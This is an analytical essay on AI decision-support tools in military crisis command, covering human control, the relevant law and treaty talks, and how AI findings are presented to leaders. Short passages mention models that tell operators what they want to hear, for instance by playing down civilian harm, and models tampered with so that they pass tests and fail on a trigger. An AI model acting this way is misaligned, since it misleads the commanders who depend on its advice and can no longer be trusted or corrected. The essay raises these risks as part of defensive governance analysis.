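Military definitions of command tie decision authority to an identifiable person. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition, which covers the "authority, responsibilities and activities" of commanders, and an American one that requires "a properly designated commander". A military cannot dismiss or court-martial software, so the authority always formally stays with a person.

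That person may still have little control over the decision she approves. Imagine that at 9 pm the leader's screen shows a recommendation to send bombers, and the crews need an answer by 9:10. To control the decision, she needs time, information, alternatives and the power to refuse. She has ten minutes, but checking whether the source of the blood report had access to a depot would take forty. She can read the tool's summary but not the intercepted order. Her staff haven't prepared the anti-tank missiles, so she can only send bombers or do nothing. She can approve the recommendation with one click, but to refuse it she has to write an explanation and call the defence minister.

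She could legally say no at any point, but she has no good way to tell whether she should, and the procedure makes it much easier to say yes. Leaders also faced nights like this before AI, and few decisions meet all four conditions perfectly. An agency can still check whether human approval is catching mistakes. Suppose a tool's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time and an officer has approved 200 in a row. If that officer were catching even half of the mistakes, the chance of approving 200 in a row would be less than 1%, so the officer has probably become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

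### The argument that a tool only advises

Governments have paid little attention to decision-support systems partly because many people assume that advice leaves human judgement intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. The tool does nothing until a person acts on its advice.
2. The person can judge the advice and reject it.
3. Whoever can reject advice makes the decision.

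Some tools can affect a decision without human approval. A detector that draws boxes leaves an analyst to inspect them, but when a filter drops 270 of 300 reports, nobody has to approve the omission. Defaults can also take effect without approval. If a system raises the ally's alert level at midnight unless an officer cancels the change, the level can rise because the officer was busy.

Defaults can strongly influence what people choose. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) that about 12% of people counted as consenting to organ donation in Germany, where they had to sign up, compared with more than 99% in Austria, where they had to opt out. A leader deciding whether to send bombers will pay more attention than most people give to a donor form, but a watch officer clearing routine prompts at 3 am may not.

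A leader may be unable to judge an AI system's advice, because she can't weigh evidence she has never seen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They also warn that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down the expected harm to civilians. Such advice gives the leader no reason to look further.

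The order of options can matter too. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) found that candidates in Ohio elections did about 2.5 percentage points better on average when their names came first on the ballot. The effect was stronger where voters knew less about the candidates, so order should have little effect on a well-briefed leader choosing among three options. It matters much more in a queue of 300 reports, because the reports at the bottom may never be read.

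A deadline can leave a leader able to reject the tool's advice but without enough time to judge it. If checking a recommendation takes forty minutes and she has ten, she has to rely on how much she trusts the tool in general, which is little help in judging this particular recommendation.

The power to reject an AI tool's advice is enough to make a leader responsible for the decision, because she can't blame the software for something she could have refused. But a veto gives her little control when someone else decides what to propose. If the tool offers bombers and then a full mobilisation, she can refuse both. She still won't get to consider a private message unless somebody puts it on the list.

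The argument correctly identifies who is accountable for the decision, but it doesn't show that that person had much control over it. A government can't use the argument as a reason to skip testing an advisory tool.

### Human staffs also filter and frame

Leaders have always depended on other people to choose what they see. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials like to give a policymaker three options (nuclear war, present policy and surrender) and put the one they want in the middle. In 1973, Lieutenant Siman-Tov's superior withheld the lieutenant's warning from everyone above them. If filtering and framing information takes the decision away from leaders, human staff were doing that long before AI.

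This is a good reply, and it means the tool should be compared with the staff it would replace. But software differs from a staff in ways that affect the result, including scale. An officer who overlooks the blood report misleads one headquarters, while a model that overlooks it may mislead many. Suppose five agencies each have an independent 10% chance of missing the report. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five accept the selection of a single model that also has a 10% chance of missing it, the chance is one in ten.

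People also share mistakes, as Israeli intelligence did when it relied on "the Concept", so real staffs are less independent than that sum assumes. But shared errors in software can be harder to find. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests and fail only when a particular trigger appears. A spy on the staff could do similar damage, but usually in only one office at a time.

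Using software also changes who is accountable. A commander can ask a staff officer why she left out the blood report, and can discipline her if she has no good answer. If software does her job, somebody has to take over her share of the responsibility, which includes answering for the choice of tool and its thresholds. Otherwise the staff may blame the tool and the supplier may blame the data, much as Palantir did after Minab.

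Software has one advantage over a human staff here. It can record everything it dropped, and an agency can repeat the night's work with a different ranking or order of options. The agency benefits only if it keeps the records and gives somebody time to study them.

### Which rules bind, and which reach advisory tools

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, was updated in 2023 and requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds the department but is not a law, and the department can rewrite it. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update because people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A better definition of a weapon would make little difference to tools that analyse intelligence or rank courses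 of action, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive does not cover.

One proposal is for the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force, and for operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. Naming a person takes little effort and would help after a disaster like Minab. Reviewing every target takes much more work but is possible. At 1,000 targets a day, with three stages and ten minutes per review, it would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large command could find that many people if it accepted a slower campaign.

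Even this revision would not cover the border team, because the team's assessment names no targets and nobody has opened fire. Another of the proposals, procurement standards for reliability and monitoring, could cover the team more easily. The US defence law for 2026 also requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

International humanitarian law, the law on how forces may fight, binds both sides in an armed conflict. It applies to advisory tools through the people who use them. Courts and lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, and a commander who knows nothing about the tool's testing would struggle to meet that standard. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about training, tests and risks. They also examine the unsettled question of whether states must review decision-support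 systems as they review new weapons. The law governs attacks, so it doesn't cover how the ally should work out whether Northland will launch one.

Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. These are political commitments, and their wording varies. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The statement Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 covers only the decision itself. "Informing" could include the work of software that interprets a radar alarm, but a tired officer reading the software's summary might be enough human involvement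 to satisfy the promise.

Other states can't easily check such a promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable test exists for AI, and a foreign inspector would learn little from seeing a human in the room.

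#### The Geneva decision and wider talks

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The decision does not yet restrict any weapon, and the parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate".

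It will probably not apply to advisory tools either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the convention's expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A detector wired to a missile could be part of such a combination, but one that sends its detections to an analyst would not be. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the group adopted the report on its 2024–2026 sessions in September, and asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement".

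Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: add decision-support systems to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. Adding them to the Geneva talks looks unwise, because those talks took more than ten years to produce wording with a disputed verb. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) discusses a new UN forum that may offer a separate route. The forum covers military uses of AI, a much wider subject than weapons. A US-led political declaration from 2023 also covers decision support, but it isn't legally binding.

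Suppliers can set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Neither limit would have stopped a border team from asking Claude to summarise reports or compare military options.

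| Rule or commitment | Is it binding? | Does it reach a tool that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Yes, in armed conflict | Indirectly, through the duties of the people who plan and order attacks |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Within the US Defense Department | No |
| Nuclear statements by seven states | Politically, not legally | Only where the wording covers informing the decision |
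| US-led declaration of 2023 | Politically, not legally | Yes |
| Geneva decision of November 2026 | It commits states to two years of expert work | Probably not, judging by the 2025 draft |

The most firmly binding rules concern weapons and attacks, so a government that wants to limit AI in crisis assessment will mostly have to write its own rules.

### Telling a leader what came from AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports research on how to present AI findings to decision-makers. The research was for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces national assessments, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They then gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security crisis with made-up results from a plausible AI classifier.

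The officials were much more sceptical of the AI findings than they usually are of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. In the border example, this would mean treating a detector's report of new vehicles as a reason to look again, but wanting other evidence before believing a model's account of Northland's motives. This difference in trust seems about right, because a detector is much easier to test than a model that explains motives.

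The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew more led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The same could easily happen in a crisis meeting, with the minister who understands error rates deciding for the rest.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers. The main text should make sense to someone with no technical background, and an annex should give details of the tool's performance and limitations to anyone who asks. Leaders could also have a short, optional briefing from an expert before a high-stakes meeting. The analyst who writes the assessment remains responsible for checking the tool's error rates and allowing for them in the judgement, so that the leader doesn't have to.

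To summarize many technical measures in one sentence, the analyst would first reduce them to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine these into a single rating. The rating would help determine the probability word and the statement of confidence. A single rating is convenient but can hide the information that matters most. The team's detector, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in snow, might get a "moderate" rating, which would be too low on a dry day and too high on a snowy one. The main text should name any condition affecting accuracy that applies that night.

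Most participants thought a final assessment usually needs to say only that analysts used AI. Too much detail about one tool might make leaders give its findings extra weight. Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on when to mention a tool. One workable test is to remove the tool's contribution and see whether the assessment's wording changes. If the possible bridging equipment raises the estimated chance of attack from 40% to 60%, the British term changes from "realistic possibility" to "likely". The leader should then know that software found the equipment and whether an analyst agreed.

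Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could still influence leaders after analysts judge the risk to be lower. Unless its leader must decide within minutes, the border team should send the checked assessment first.

The study is useful evidence of what officials want, but it can't show which presentation leads to better decisions. It used one scenario and 16 officials, who knew researchers were watching, and it didn't compare formats. It also dates from 2023–24, and officials who now use AI every day may be less suspicious. Less suspicion would make the layers more important, because the aim is to give leaders good reasons to trust or doubt a finding. Simply making them comfortable with AI could do harm.

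### Dividing the work in the border example

In the table below, the tool has the most freedom where a person can check its work within the 36 hours, and the least where the answer depends on values or can't be undone. The tool is not allowed to recommend a response. If a tool built a good record in real crises, its recommendations would be worth considering, but the leader would still have to say how bad each mistake would be.

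The agency should write the stopping rules before a crisis, because a team that has relied on a tool for 30 hours will be reluctant to give it up. It should also name someone who can switch the tool off, and practise the slower method that replaces it. The numbers here are examples, and a real agency would set them from its own tests.

| Task | What the tool may do | What a person must check | Who decides | When to stop using the tool |
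|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and summarise reports | Search all the reports and cite passages | The cited passages and the log of unopened files | The all-source analyst decides what to use as evidence | It invents an answer to a test question that the reports can't answer |
| Find vehicles in images | Draw boxes and mark changes | A sample of boxes, and the dates of the image and the site's label | The imagery analyst decides what the image shows | Analysts reject more than a third of the sample, or snow falls and nobody has tested it in snow |
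| Sort reports and raise alerts | Rank the queue and alert the watch officer | Items just below the threshold and items planted as tests | The commander sets the threshold, and the watch officer decides whom to wake | It misses more than one planted item in five, or decoys flood the queue |
| Suggest and challenge explanations | Add to the list that analysts have already written | Whether any evidence could tell the explanations apart | The all-source analyst decides which to pursue | It changes its view when told what the leader believes |
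| Estimate the chance of attack | Give a figure and list its sources | The base rate, and whether any report counts twice | The head of the team decides on the estimate | Nobody can establish which reports it used |
| Play Northland in a wargame | Suggest reactions | Whether Northland could carry them out, and what the first sign would be | The team decides which reactions to watch for | People start treating the share of runs that end in attack as a forecast |
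| Draft the assessment | Shorten the background and check wording against the standards | Every key judgement and caveat | The head of the team approves the text | Correcting the draft takes longer than writing it |
| List possible responses | Add to the staff's list, with the options in random order | Whether each option is legal and practical | The leader decides which to consider | The staff stop writing their own list first |
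| Choose a response | Show how the choice depends on the cost of each mistake | The evidence behind the estimate, and how the choice might look to Northland | The leader | It starts to recommend one option |
| Send the order | Transmit the signed text and confirm receipt | That the text matches the leader's choice | The leader, through the commander | The text that arrives differs from the text she signed |
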